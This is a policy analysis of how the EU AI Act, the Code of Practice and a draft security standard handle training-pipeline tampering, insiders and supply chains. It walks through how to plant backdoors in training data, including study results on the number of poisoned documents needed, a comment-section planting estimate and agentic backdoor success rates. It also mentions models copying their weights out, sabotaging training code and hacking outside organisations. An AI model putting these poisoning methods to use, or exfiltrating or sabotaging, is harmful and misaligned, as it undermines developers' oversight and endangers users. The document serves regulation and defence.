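The training pipeline consists of the data, code, machines and people that produce a model's weights. Someone who tampers with it can change what the finished model does, and the developer may release the model without noticing. Two of the draft standard's five attack families, data poisoning and model poisoning, concern such tampering, and clause 11.4 is titled "Poisoning resistance testing". A model provider could therefore use more of the draft against tampering than against theft. The main gaps concern the developer's own staff and models.

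### How data poisoning works

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Programs called crawlers copy much of that text from the web. An attacker can exploit this process in five steps.

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a string of characters that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, and a behaviour that should follow it.
2. They write documents in which the behaviour follows the trigger and publish them where a crawler will find them.
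3. A crawler copies some of the documents, and some of those get through the developer's filters into the training data.
4. During training, each of these documents adjusts the weights slightly, so that the behaviour becomes more likely after the trigger. Ordinary documents do little to reverse this because they don't contain the trigger.
5. Once the model is in use, the attacker types the trigger or plants it in something the model will read.

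The result is a backdoor. The model behaves normally until it meets the trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem.

A model's training data has already been poisoned outside the laboratory, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI models. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later allowed users to get round the model's safety rules.

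### How many documents does it take?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. Large models therefore looked fairly safe, since even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters.

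The researchers normally trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

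The researchers measured success with perplexity, a score that is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The attack needed no more poisoned documents on the largest models than on the smallest, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

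The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. For a model with P parameters, the poisoned share of the training data was therefore

share = (250 × 1,680) / (20 × P).

This gives 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the pattern held for a model with one trillion parameters, about one token in 48 million would be enough.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected dataset. Souly and colleagues taught a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

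Anthropic restricts its finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, such as producing gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

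### Does later training remove the backdoor?

Two studies from 2026 point in different directions.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever it encountered a file path containing the word "anthropic". An attacker would not need to plant this trigger, because such paths could already exist on the victim's computer.

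When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest, so the attack worked better on larger models. The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

However, this attack took about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the gibberish one. In a single training run, Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, and the attack worked on 1.4% of requests. A more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned documents.

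In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted opinions, such as that Boeing is better than Airbus, instead of a trigger. Before fine-tuning, models with a poisoning rate of 0.1% chose the favoured company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the effect shrank to 7.4 points in the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, and to 2.6 points in the largest, with 1.3 billion. In this experiment, the larger models lost more of the effect. One possible explanation is that later training changes how a model answers ordinary questions but leaves its response to a rare trigger unchanged.

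Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach the training data if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of websites. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the quality filters. The chance of success for a randomly chosen page is therefore

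0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get 250 comments into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages and post on roughly 6,300 of them, which a program could do. But the comments averaged under 40 words, much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment, so 250 might not be enough. The estimate also relies on one published set of filters, and AI companies may use stricter ones.

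### Can anyone check that much data?

A provider with a small dataset can look for poisoned records by reading a sample. Suppose the recruitment company has 5,000 old applications and someone has tampered with 250 of them. A random sample of 100 would contain at least one tampered application more than 99% of the time.

The largest model in the gibberish experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average document had 1,000 tokens. A random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned ones, and a reviewer would still have to recognise that the document was poisoned. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a complete manual check as infeasible at this scale.

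An automatic filter can scan all the training data, but it has to catch nearly all the poison, because an attacker can offset a filter that removes 99% by publishing a hundred times as much. Gibberish is also unusually easy to spot, whereas the most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment were ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change that mentioned the malicious command in passing. Fake conversations worked far less well, succeeding on only 3.2% of the same kind of request in the largest model.

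Knowing how the attack works may not help either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, in fine-tuning examples that never mentioned the preferred subject. Even filters given a full description of the attack caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples. However, this attack's success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, not their number, so a large clean dataset would offer some protection.

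The survey lists other defences, including rating the reliability of sources, removing near-duplicates and controlling who can change the data. But strict filters can also remove minority dialects and specialised technical material.

The draft's five subclauses on data poisoning may include such methods, but only their headings are public. The subclauses take up about two pages in total. The clause on poisoning tests is also known only from its heading, and it is less than a page long, judging by the page numbers in CEN-CENELEC's table of contents.

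The recruitment company could test its tool directly by poisoning a copy of its training data, retraining the tool and checking whether the rankings changed. The developer of a systemic-risk model could hardly repeat its training run for a test. It would have to experiment on much smaller models, and the results of the 2026 studies conflict on whether larger models are more or less vulnerable. It could also search the finished model for backdoors, but it would not know which trigger to try.

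Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. This works whatever the trigger is. But it protects only the system where the checks are installed, and a model developer cannot make every company that uses its model install them.

### Model poisoning and malicious files

In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model or the training process directly. Someone with access to the training computers could overwrite some of the weights in a saved copy, or alter the program that decides which answers to reward. The draft's definition covers both. This makes it more useful to systemic-risk developers than the Act's narrower wording about pre-trained components, because these developers usually train their main models from scratch. The measures in clause 10.2 are again known only from headings,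 one of which refers to "impact limitation".

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a less obvious way to attack the pipeline. Developers can let an agent practise on websites or other tools and then train it on a record of what it did. An attacker who controls one of those websites can influence the record without touching the developer's files. The draft's definition of data poisoning probably covers this attack, because the attacker manipulates data that the developer uses for training.

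A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Most of the file is numbers, but some formats also allow instructions for rebuilding the model when a program loads it. An attacker can add malicious instructions to such a file and upload it to a model-sharing website. If an engineer downloads and loads the model, perhaps to compare it with the company's own, the hidden code runs with the engineer's permissions and may be able to copy passwords or change training data. The model can still work perfectly, so testing its answers would not reveal the malware.

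CEN-CENELEC call this a "model deserialization attack" and give embedded scripts and custom layers as examples, but the public text contains no measures against it. A developer can avoid much of the danger by accepting only formats that store numbers and no code. The Code's closest measure is regular software updates, which don't help if the program is running the instructions as its designers intended.

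### Insiders who can change the model

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that insiders' legitimate access makes it easier for them to poison training data or insert triggers. It cites a Reuters story, based on a Chinese news source, about an intern who allegedly sabotaged a company's model training by altering code.

Many of the Code's protections against theft control who can read or copy the weights. An engineer who works on the training code also needs permission to change it, and can do harm without copying anything. Appendix 4.4 of the Code, as given in the Future of Life Institute's edition, lists four objectives for protecting against insider threats. The table compares them with the public parts of the draft.

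| The Code's objective | Measure in the Code | The draft | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights from people who seek a job to reach them | Background checks on staff and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights | Absent | No text or heading |
| Make staff aware of insider threats | Training on how to recognise and report them | Absent | No text or heading |
| Reduce the risk of a model copying itself out | Sandboxes | Absent | No text or heading |
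| Reduce the risk of sabotage to training and use | Checking training data for signs of tampering | Covered, at least for the data | Headings 10.1, 10.2 and 11.4 |

Appendix 4.5 adds periodic tests of staff integrity, which the public parts of the draft also lack.

However, the draft looks more thorough than the Code on tampering. The Code has one short measure, checking the training data, while the draft has ten subclauses on data and model poisoning as well as a clause on testing. The Code's brevity here fits Banerjee and Aarne's argument that governments and companies pay too little attention to the integrity of AI models (their freedom from secret changes) compared with the theft of weights. If the draft's subclauses prove practical for very large datasets, a signatory could use them to meet the Code's objective on sabotage.

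Neither document clearly covers an engineer who changes the training code. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can secretly alter, and many software companies require a second person to approve each change. Appendix 4.4 contains neither measure. Annex B of the draft has a heading on "software engineering best practice processes", which would normally include review by a second person, but the annex contains only recommendations.

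Even a developer that did all this might not stop a professional spy. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

### Is an employee a "third party"?

Article 15(5) requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". In ordinary language, an employee of the provider is not a third party, even if they act without permission. The term fits contractors better. Developers often pay outside workers to write or rate fine-tuning examples, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate such a group. These workers belong to another organisation, and nobody has authorised them to poison the data.

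There is also an argument that attacks by employees are covered. The article's list of attacks, which CEN-CENELEC repeat in the draft's scope, includes "attacks trying to manipulate the training dataset" without specifying who carries them out. The draft's definitions of data poisoning and model poisoning do not require the attacker to be an outsider. On this reading, a provider must take measures against poisoned data regardless of who put it there.

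A check that finds tampered data works the same way whether an outsider or an employee did the tampering. The narrower reading matters more for measures aimed at people, because a provider could reasonably conclude that a duty concerning third parties does not require it to vet its own engineers. This would leave a serious weakness, since an engineer who knows how the filters work can design poisoned data that gets through them.

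### Can a model be an insider?

AI developers increasingly let models write code and run experiments, sometimes including work on the next model. A model with such access could in principle copy its own weights to an outside computer or deliberately write faulty training code. The Code lists "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models" among insider threats. Banerjee and Aarne also list misaligned AI agents, whose goals conflict with those of their developers, as threats alongside states, human insiders and terrorist groups.

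Article 15(5) covers attacks by third parties, so it is very hard to apply to a model that causes harm without anyone's prompting. The model is not a person or an organisation, so it does not count as a party. If an outsider hijacks the model with a hidden instruction, the outsider is the third party and the article applies.

The draft's "model flaws" family would cover a model that exploits its own flaw only on a very loose reading. According to one note, flaws exist independently of external attacks, which makes this family look more promising, but the definition requires that someone or something exploits the flaw to compromise the system. Self-copying and sabotage by a model don't appear in any of the public headings.

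The Code's measure against self-copying is the sandbox, a closed environment that protects only if engineers configure it correctly. If they leave it connected to the internet by mistake, the model can reach outside systems.

### When does protection have to begin?

Article 15 sets requirements for a product. The provider of a recruitment tool has to think about security while developing it, and the draft's scope covers the system's life cycle. But the duty applies only if the provider puts the system on the market or into service. If the provider finds poisoned job applications in the training data in March, retrains the tool and starts selling it in June, the finished tool can still comply. If the provider abandons the tool in April, Article 15 never applies.

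A systemic-risk model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. A thief can steal it during training, and a backdoored model that helps write the training code for the next model could pass its faults on to that model. The Code therefore requires security "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release.

The Code may also require signatories to document their precautions while training is still under way. A signatory must finalise its safety and security framework, which describes these precautions, within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. A provider may have to give that notification before training ends.

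The Code could still delay protection, because it introduces measures in stages and exempts models that are less capable than one available for download. The exemption probably does not cover a new model just because it can do very little early in training, since signatories must base their security goal on the model's expected capabilities as well as its current ones. Read literally, though, the exemption would cover almost every new model at that stage.

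Introducing measures in stages makes some sense against theft, since a half-trained model may be worth little to a thief. It works poorly against poisoning, because an attacker can plant documents on the web months before training starts, and the developer has to look for them before the model has any capabilities.

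## Do the two regimes agree on how much security is enough?

Neither regime requires perfect security, and both leave much of the judgement to the provider. But under the draft standard, a provider works out how much protection its AI system needs from what the system is for and how people will use it, while under the Code, the provider starts from who might attack the model and what they could do with it.

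### The draft: purpose and context

According to the draft's introduction, the aim is an "appropriate" level of security, given the system's intended purpose, its operational context and foreseeable misuse. This works well for the recruitment tool. Its purpose is to rank applicants, so they are the people most at risk, since they could miss out on a job or have their data leaked. Its context includes a public web form and busy recruiters. Foreseeable misuse might include an employer using the scores to choose whom to dismiss. From these facts, the company can reasonably decide to put a lot of effort into defending against hidden instructions in CVs and very little into defending against foreign spies.

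Two of the four principles in CEN-CENELEC's introduction limit what a provider has to achieve. Principle 3 lets a provider justify an alternative when a technique is not reasonably attainable. Principle 4 states that nobody can eliminate every risk, so the draft offers no guarantee against all attacks and aims for "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation".

The "objective criteria" promised in the scope may appear in clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", but only its heading is public. For prompt injection, a criterion might be a maximum success rate, such as one in 1,000 attempts. The recruitment company could probably accept that rate, since a recruiter can correct an occasional wrong score. A maximum success rate is much less useful for weight theft, because a thief needs to succeed only once and the provider cannot get the weights back.

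### The Code: attackers and capabilities

Measure 6.1 of the Code requires each signatory to define a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its security should withstand. The goal must cover insiders, "non-state external threats" and any other attackers the signatory expects.

The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition describes the non-state attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. Signatories must defend against at least this group, so they cannot plan only for amateurs.

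The Code's minimum security goal does not cover foreign intelligence services. A signatory that expects them to attack must add them to its goal, but the Code does not specify what skills or budget to assume they have. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore prepare for intelligence services with very different skills and budgets.

The goal must also reflect what the model can do now and what the signatory expects it to do later. For each of the four main systemic risks, the signatory defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then describes the security needed at each tier. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests have underestimated the model or the model improves after testing.

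The Code lets each signatory define its own tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, shows what a tier might look like. A model reaches the template's cyberattack tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must be able to stop most malicious attackers from stealing its weights, a security level taken from a scale by the research organisation RAND. METR warns that the measures in its template may not be sufficient.

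### The same words, different demands

The Commission's request and the Code both refer to the "state of the art", but they define it differently. Under the request, accepted good practice is enough, while the Code's glossary defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". If CEN-CENELEC follow the Commission's definition, a well-established defence could count as state of the art under the standard but not under the Code.

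The rules on alternatives differ too. Suppose a developer has too much training data to check all of it for tampering. Under Principle 3, it could explain that a full check is not reasonably attainable and check a sample instead, although a strict assessor might ask whether sampling worked nearly as well.

Under Measure 6.2 of the Code, the sample would have to achieve the same objective as the full check. But that objective is only "reduction of the risk of sabotage", and almost any check reduces the risk a little. The developer's measures must also meet the Security Goal, which is stricter. If ten professionals could easily get poisoned documents past the sample, the developer would need to do more.

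### Why a model's purpose is a poor guide

Gemini's developer could describe the model's intended purpose as helping people with a wide range of tasks, but that description is too broad to determine how much security the weights need. The developer also cannot assess every use separately, because it does not know most of the products that other companies will build on the model.

The Act does not tie the model duty to one use either. According to *Recital 114* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, providers must ensure adequate security whether they offer a model on its own or as part of a system or product.

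Purpose is an even worse guide to how much security is enough when someone steals the model, because the provider's terms of use and safeguards do not bind the thief. "Foreseeable misuse" helps a little, since a developer can foresee that criminals would want an unrestricted copy. However, the phrase most naturally refers to people misusing the provider's system. A thief with a private copy no longer needs that system and can harm people who don't use it.

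### One theft, three ratings

A developer might sell a chatbot app built on a model that is very good at finding security holes. If a thief copied the model's weights from a backup and used them to attack hospitals that had never used the app, the app would still work perfectly.

Suppose the developer estimated a 1% chance of such a theft each year and expected to lose 100 million euros in sales if it happened. It also estimated a 10% chance that a thief would attack hospitals, costing them 20 billion euros. Better security for the backup would cost 5 million euros a year and halve the chance of theft. These figures are invented, but they show how much the choice of method matters.

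| Method | What the developer considers | Expected loss per year | Is the security system worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk, read narrowly | Its own lost sales | €1 million | No, it saves only €0.5 million |
| The Act's general definition of risk, which the draft repeats | Harm to anyone, here added to the lost sales | €21 million | Yes, it saves €10.5 million |
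| The Code's Security Goal | Whether ten professionals could reach the weights | Not needed for this test | Yes, if it is needed to stop them |

The narrow reading relies on the definition's note about harm to an organisation. The theft would still count as an incident, because another note includes damage to the confidentiality of the system's assets. But the developer could rate it as a moderate business problem.

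The general definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, no matter who is harmed. Harm to the hospitals therefore counts, but the result still depends heavily on the estimated probability. If the developer put the chance of theft at 0.01% instead of 1%, the expected loss would fall to 210,000 euros and the security system would again look like a waste of money.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, criticise multiplying probability by severity because it can make an extreme but unlikely harm look minimal. They also warn of "risk hacking", where companies choose the method that gives the most convenient answer. A developer could argue, for instance, that the probability of theft is zero because nobody has ever stolen its weights. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies that severity comes first and probability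 matters only afterwards. Clause 9.2 of the draft might adopt that order, but only its heading is public.

The Code also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and they could get those estimates wrong too. But a low estimate would not let them remove the ten professionals from the Security Goal.

### Is it only a difference of degree?

There is a good argument that the two regimes use the same scale and that models rank higher on it. Recital 115, in the AI Act Service Desk's edition, suggests protections for models that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". The draft's scope uses almost the same words for high-risk systems. The Code also refers to the Act's general definition of risk when it explains how to identify systemic risks.

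On this view, a model developer could simply follow the draft's steps, listing the ten professionals as a threat under clause 8 and including the hospitals' losses in its risk assessment under clause 9. The severity of those losses would then justify much stronger protection than a recruitment tool needs.

The public text allows a developer to count harm to outsiders but does not require it, so a developer could count only its own lost sales. The missing text of clause 9 might settle this, but two other problems with the draft would remain.

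Clause 9.3 of the draft standard has a heading on risk acceptance, but the draft leaves overall risk management to other rules, including the decision about when a risk is too high to accept. For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the Act sets the limit by requiring that the risk remaining after all the provider's measures be acceptable. Article 9 does not apply to model providers, so a developer that adopted only the security standard would need to take its limit from another source. One such source is Measure 4.2 of the Code, under which signatories may proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable.

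The other problem is that the developer could document a risk in its assessment and still have no instructions for addressing it. Even if it rated the theft of its backup as its most serious risk, the headings of clause 10 do not point to any measure for protecting a backup, and the introduction excludes conventional security.

Clause 9 could still be useful to a developer that already follows the Code. The developer could take from the Code the attackers to defend against, the harm to outsiders to consider and the limit on acceptable risk, then use the draft's process to apply them to AI-specific attacks. The Code would then determine how much security was enough.

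### Who checks the provider's judgement?

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43*, from its online edition of the Act, sets out different routes:

- **Recruitment tools and most other Annex III systems:** The provider carries out the assessment itself, without a notified body.
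- **Biometric systems, such as some face recognition tools:** The provider can assess itself if it has fully applied the harmonised standards. If it has applied only part of them, or they don't exist, it needs a notified body.
- **Many products under Annex I, such as medical devices:** The AI requirements become part of the assessment under the existing product law, which may involve a notified body.

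The July 2026 amendments also changed Article 43, but the Commission's online text does not yet include those changes. Under the older text, a finished standard could save a biometrics company the cost of an outside assessment. A model developer would not get this benefit, because Article 43 applies only to high-risk systems.

An assessment can also be superficial. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into practical checks. Its only check under "robustness to attacks" is whether the provider has carried out adversarial testing. An assessor could complete this check without asking how many attacks succeeded. Clear acceptance criteria in clause 11.9 would make such a superficial assessment harder.

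A signatory of the Code also judges its own security, but it must send its reasoning to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.3, its Model Report must describe the Security Goal, all the security measures and how they meet the goal. The report must also compare the measures with relevant international standards or other guidance and justify any alternatives. Measure 7.4 requires the Model Report to include any available reports from outside security reviewers.

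The AI Office normally receives this report by the time the model goes on the market, and the Code does not require the signatory to wait for approval. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it does not have to include the security details from Measure 7.3. The AI Office might therefore not learn how a developer protects its weights until three weeks after the release.

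Appendix 4.5 of the Code requires signatories to test their security in practice:

- Frequent red-teaming, in which testers try to break in, checks access to both networks and buildings.
- Bug bounties pay members of the public who find holes in the services that face the internet.
- Monitoring software on all networks and devices looks for suspicious activity, and a security team responds to its alerts.
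- Independent experts review the security regularly if the company's own expertise is inadequate.

The condition on outside reviews is a weakness, because an overconfident company is unlikely to call its own experts inadequate. The draft has a heading on red-team testing (11.8), but because it excludes conventional security, those tests probably target the AI system and not the building. None of its public headings mentions bug bounties or independent reviewers.

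The two regimes also repeat their checks at different times. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For its most capable models, a signatory must normally update the Model Report at least every six months. It must also update the report if, for example, a serious incident involving a similar model undermines its reasons for judging the risks acceptable. The signatory's schedule suits model security better, because attackers can improve while the model stays the same.

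The AI Office may struggle to examine all these reports closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's chapter had recommended 100 staff for the Office's safety unit.

But its powers are considerable. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The following month, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Commission's answer could give developers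 their first official indication of what "adequate" security means during testing, well before any standard does.

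## What happens when a systemic-risk model sits inside a high-risk system?

The draft standard indirectly covers a systemic-risk model when another company builds a high-risk system on it, because the standards should, as the JRC asked, also work for systems that contain a general-purpose model. For example, a company that sells a recruitment tool has to show that the tool is secure, even though the model that reads the CVs comes from another company, which holds much of the evidence about it.

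### What can the recruitment company check for itself?

The company can attack its finished tool with as many manipulated CVs as it likes. These tests may show that the tool is easy to fool, but they are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the company doesn't know the trigger. The company also can't learn from them which weaknesses the model's provider has found but not yet fixed.

The table compares some headings in CEN-CENELEC's draft with the European Commission's *Annex XII*, the Act's minimum list of information for companies that build on a general-purpose model. The text under the headings is not public, so the middle columns show what evidence the headings suggest.

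| Heading in the draft | What the company can check | What only the model's provider knows | Nearest item in Annex XII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (10.1, 11.4) | Its own past applications and job descriptions | Whether anyone screened the original training data for tampering, and with what result | Type and origin of the data, and curation methods |
| Model poisoning (10.2) | Whether a downloaded file matches the original | Who could change the weights or the training code | None |
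| Model flaws (10.5, 11.7) | How the tool responds to known attacks | Unpublished weaknesses and internal test results | None |
| Life cycle triggers (11.2) | Whether the tool still passes its tests | When and how the model will change | Release date and versions of related software |

### What must the model's provider hand over?

Article 53(1)(b) of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and give it to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems. Most of the items Annex XII requires in this documentation help with integration, such as the model's intended tasks, licence, number of parameters and maximum input size. None of the items concerns vulnerabilities, poisoning checks or security tests.

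The recruitment company could argue that it is entitled to more information. The annex is only a minimum, and the documentation must also enable the company to understand the model's limitations and comply with its own duties, which include Article 15(5). A tendency to obey instructions hidden in documents is surely a limitation. But Article 53(1)(b) also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so the provider could mention the tendency in one sentence and withhold the test results. A signatory of the Code records much more about security in its Model Report, but sends that report to the AI Office, not to its customers.

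Article 25, on responsibilities along the supply chain, goes further. Paragraph 4, as given in *Article 25*, the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies a model for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply fully with the Act. This duty takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk duties. The amending regulation of July 2026 added breaches of this paragraph to the offences that carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

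Paragraph 4 doesn't list what the agreement must contain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests what suppliers might share to support compliance with Article 15, including possible vulnerabilities, existing safeguards, the scope of testing, and patches. He would let suppliers decline any request that isn't necessary for a specific legal duty, but would allow broader requests about components that strongly influence the system's risks. This should help the recruitment company, since the language model produces the scores.

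Schnurr warns that malicious actors could exploit this information. A list of unfixed weaknesses would be unlikely to stay secret if a developer sent it to thousands of business customers. He therefore suggests that the most sensitive details could go to an authority or a trusted third party. For example, the developer and the recruitment company could agree by contract that an auditor will examine the developer's poisoning checks and report only the result to the company. Sending the details to an authority is harder to fit under Article 25(4), because the supplier owes its help to the system's provider.

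Article 25(2) is more explicit about weaknesses, but it covers existing AI systems rather than models. If an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

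Neither Annex XII nor Article 25(4) mentions the evidence that matters most here, so the recruitment company has to negotiate for the results of poisoning checks, the list of unfixed flaws, and the record of who could alter the model.

### A model reached through an interface

If the company uses the model through an interface, its tool sends each CV to the provider's servers and receives a score. The company doesn't have the weights and can test the model only from outside. According to Schnurr, it typically also has no access to the provider's logs. After a successful attack, it might have the manipulated CV and the strange score but no record of how the model processed the CV.

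The provider can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. But it can also change or retire the model when it likes, and the company then has to retest its tool. Replacing the language model could also end the exemption for tools on the market before December 2027, because the replacement may well count as a significant design change.

The chain is longer if the company buys access from a cloud provider that hosts other developers' models. The company then has a contract with the cloud provider but may have none with the model's developer. Schnurr compares two solutions. The company could make a separate agreement with every supplier, including some it may be unable to identify, or it could deal only with its direct supplier, which would get the information from its own suppliers.

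He recommends the second arrangement, which is clearly more practical, but Article 25(4) barely covers agreements further up the chain. The developer would still have to give the recruitment company the Annex XII documentation, but any further evidence on poisoning would depend on the developer's contract with the cloud provider.

### A model with downloadable weights

A company that downloads the weights can test the model much more thoroughly. It can calculate which changes to a CV would raise the score most, keep its own logs, and stay on one version for as long as it likes. But it can't see the original training data or tell from the weights alone whether someone poisoned them.

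It also has the new task of making sure that nobody has tampered with its copy, for instance by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with one the developer has published. It must also install any fixes itself, because the developer has no control over copies that other people have downloaded.

The Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duty, but under Article 53(2) this exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. Article 25(4) has a separate open-source exemption, but it does not cover any general-purpose models. The text of the Act therefore requires the developer of a downloadable systemic-risk model to have a written agreement with each company that builds the model into a high-risk system.

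Such agreements are hard to imagine in practice, since thousands of people may download a model without telling the developer what they want it for. Schnurr proposes applying Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning the system. That would spare the developer most of these agreements, but the article itself contains no such limit. If regulators adopted his proposal, the recruitment company might get only the Annex XII documentation. The Code's security commitment wouldn't help either, because it stops applying to a model once the public can download the weights.

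### One company with both duties

If Google sold a recruitment tool built on Gemini, it would already have the evidence that an independent recruitment company has to ask for. It could check Gemini's training data for poisoning once and use the results to meet its duties under both Article 15(5) and Article 55.

Separate subsidiaries might still need a contract with each other. In its alert on the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) expects the rule on written agreements to affect arrangements within corporate groups as well as those with outside suppliers.

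Supervision is simpler in this case because the amending regulation gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but not recruitment. The AI Office could therefore compare what Google says about poisoning in the tool's documentation with what it says in Gemini's Model Report.

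When different companies make the tool and the model, a national authority normally supervises the tool while the AI Office supervises the model. If the national authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, Article 75(3) allows it to ask the AI Office to enforce access. An official investigating the recruitment tool might therefore see evidence about the model that the tool's provider never obtained.

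### Could customers turn the standard into a commercial norm?

Customers could push model providers towards the standard without any change in the law. The written agreement under Article 25(4) must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and the finished standard would be an obvious source to cite. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. If those terms cited the standard, small companies could use them instead of drafting the technical demands themselves.

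Model providers might welcome this because they could prepare one set of answers, arranged by the standard's clauses, instead of filling in a different questionnaire for every customer. Schnurr is concerned that suppliers with many customers could be flooded with broad or speculative requests.

Companies sometimes adopt standards that the law doesn't require. Many cloud providers hold certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, a general information security standard, largely because business customers ask for them. Some AI developers, including Anthropic in January 2025, have also obtained certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. But those standards cover how an organisation manages its work, whereas prEN 18282 covers a particular AI system. A model provider could offer evidence for some of its clauses but could not sensibly claim to follow all of them.

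Schnurr reports that companies building on AI models are already seeking clarity from their suppliers about the high-risk duties, and that the delay to the standards makes this harder. Heaton (2026), in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*, encourages small British businesses to use the new rules to get more information. In Greece, a guide from the business federation SEV warns companies that a supplier's assurance is not enough, according to a November 2026 report by Newpost. This evidence is modest because it is mostly advice to buyers and includes no contract that cites prEN 18282.

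There are also strong reasons to doubt that the standard will spread this way. A small recruitment company has little power to change the terms of a developer like Google. If the developer refuses to share its test results, the company may be able to justify an alternative under Principle 3 of the draft. For example, it could document that it had no access to the training data and so restricted what the model could do. If this exception is easy to use, the company has less need for the developer's evidence.

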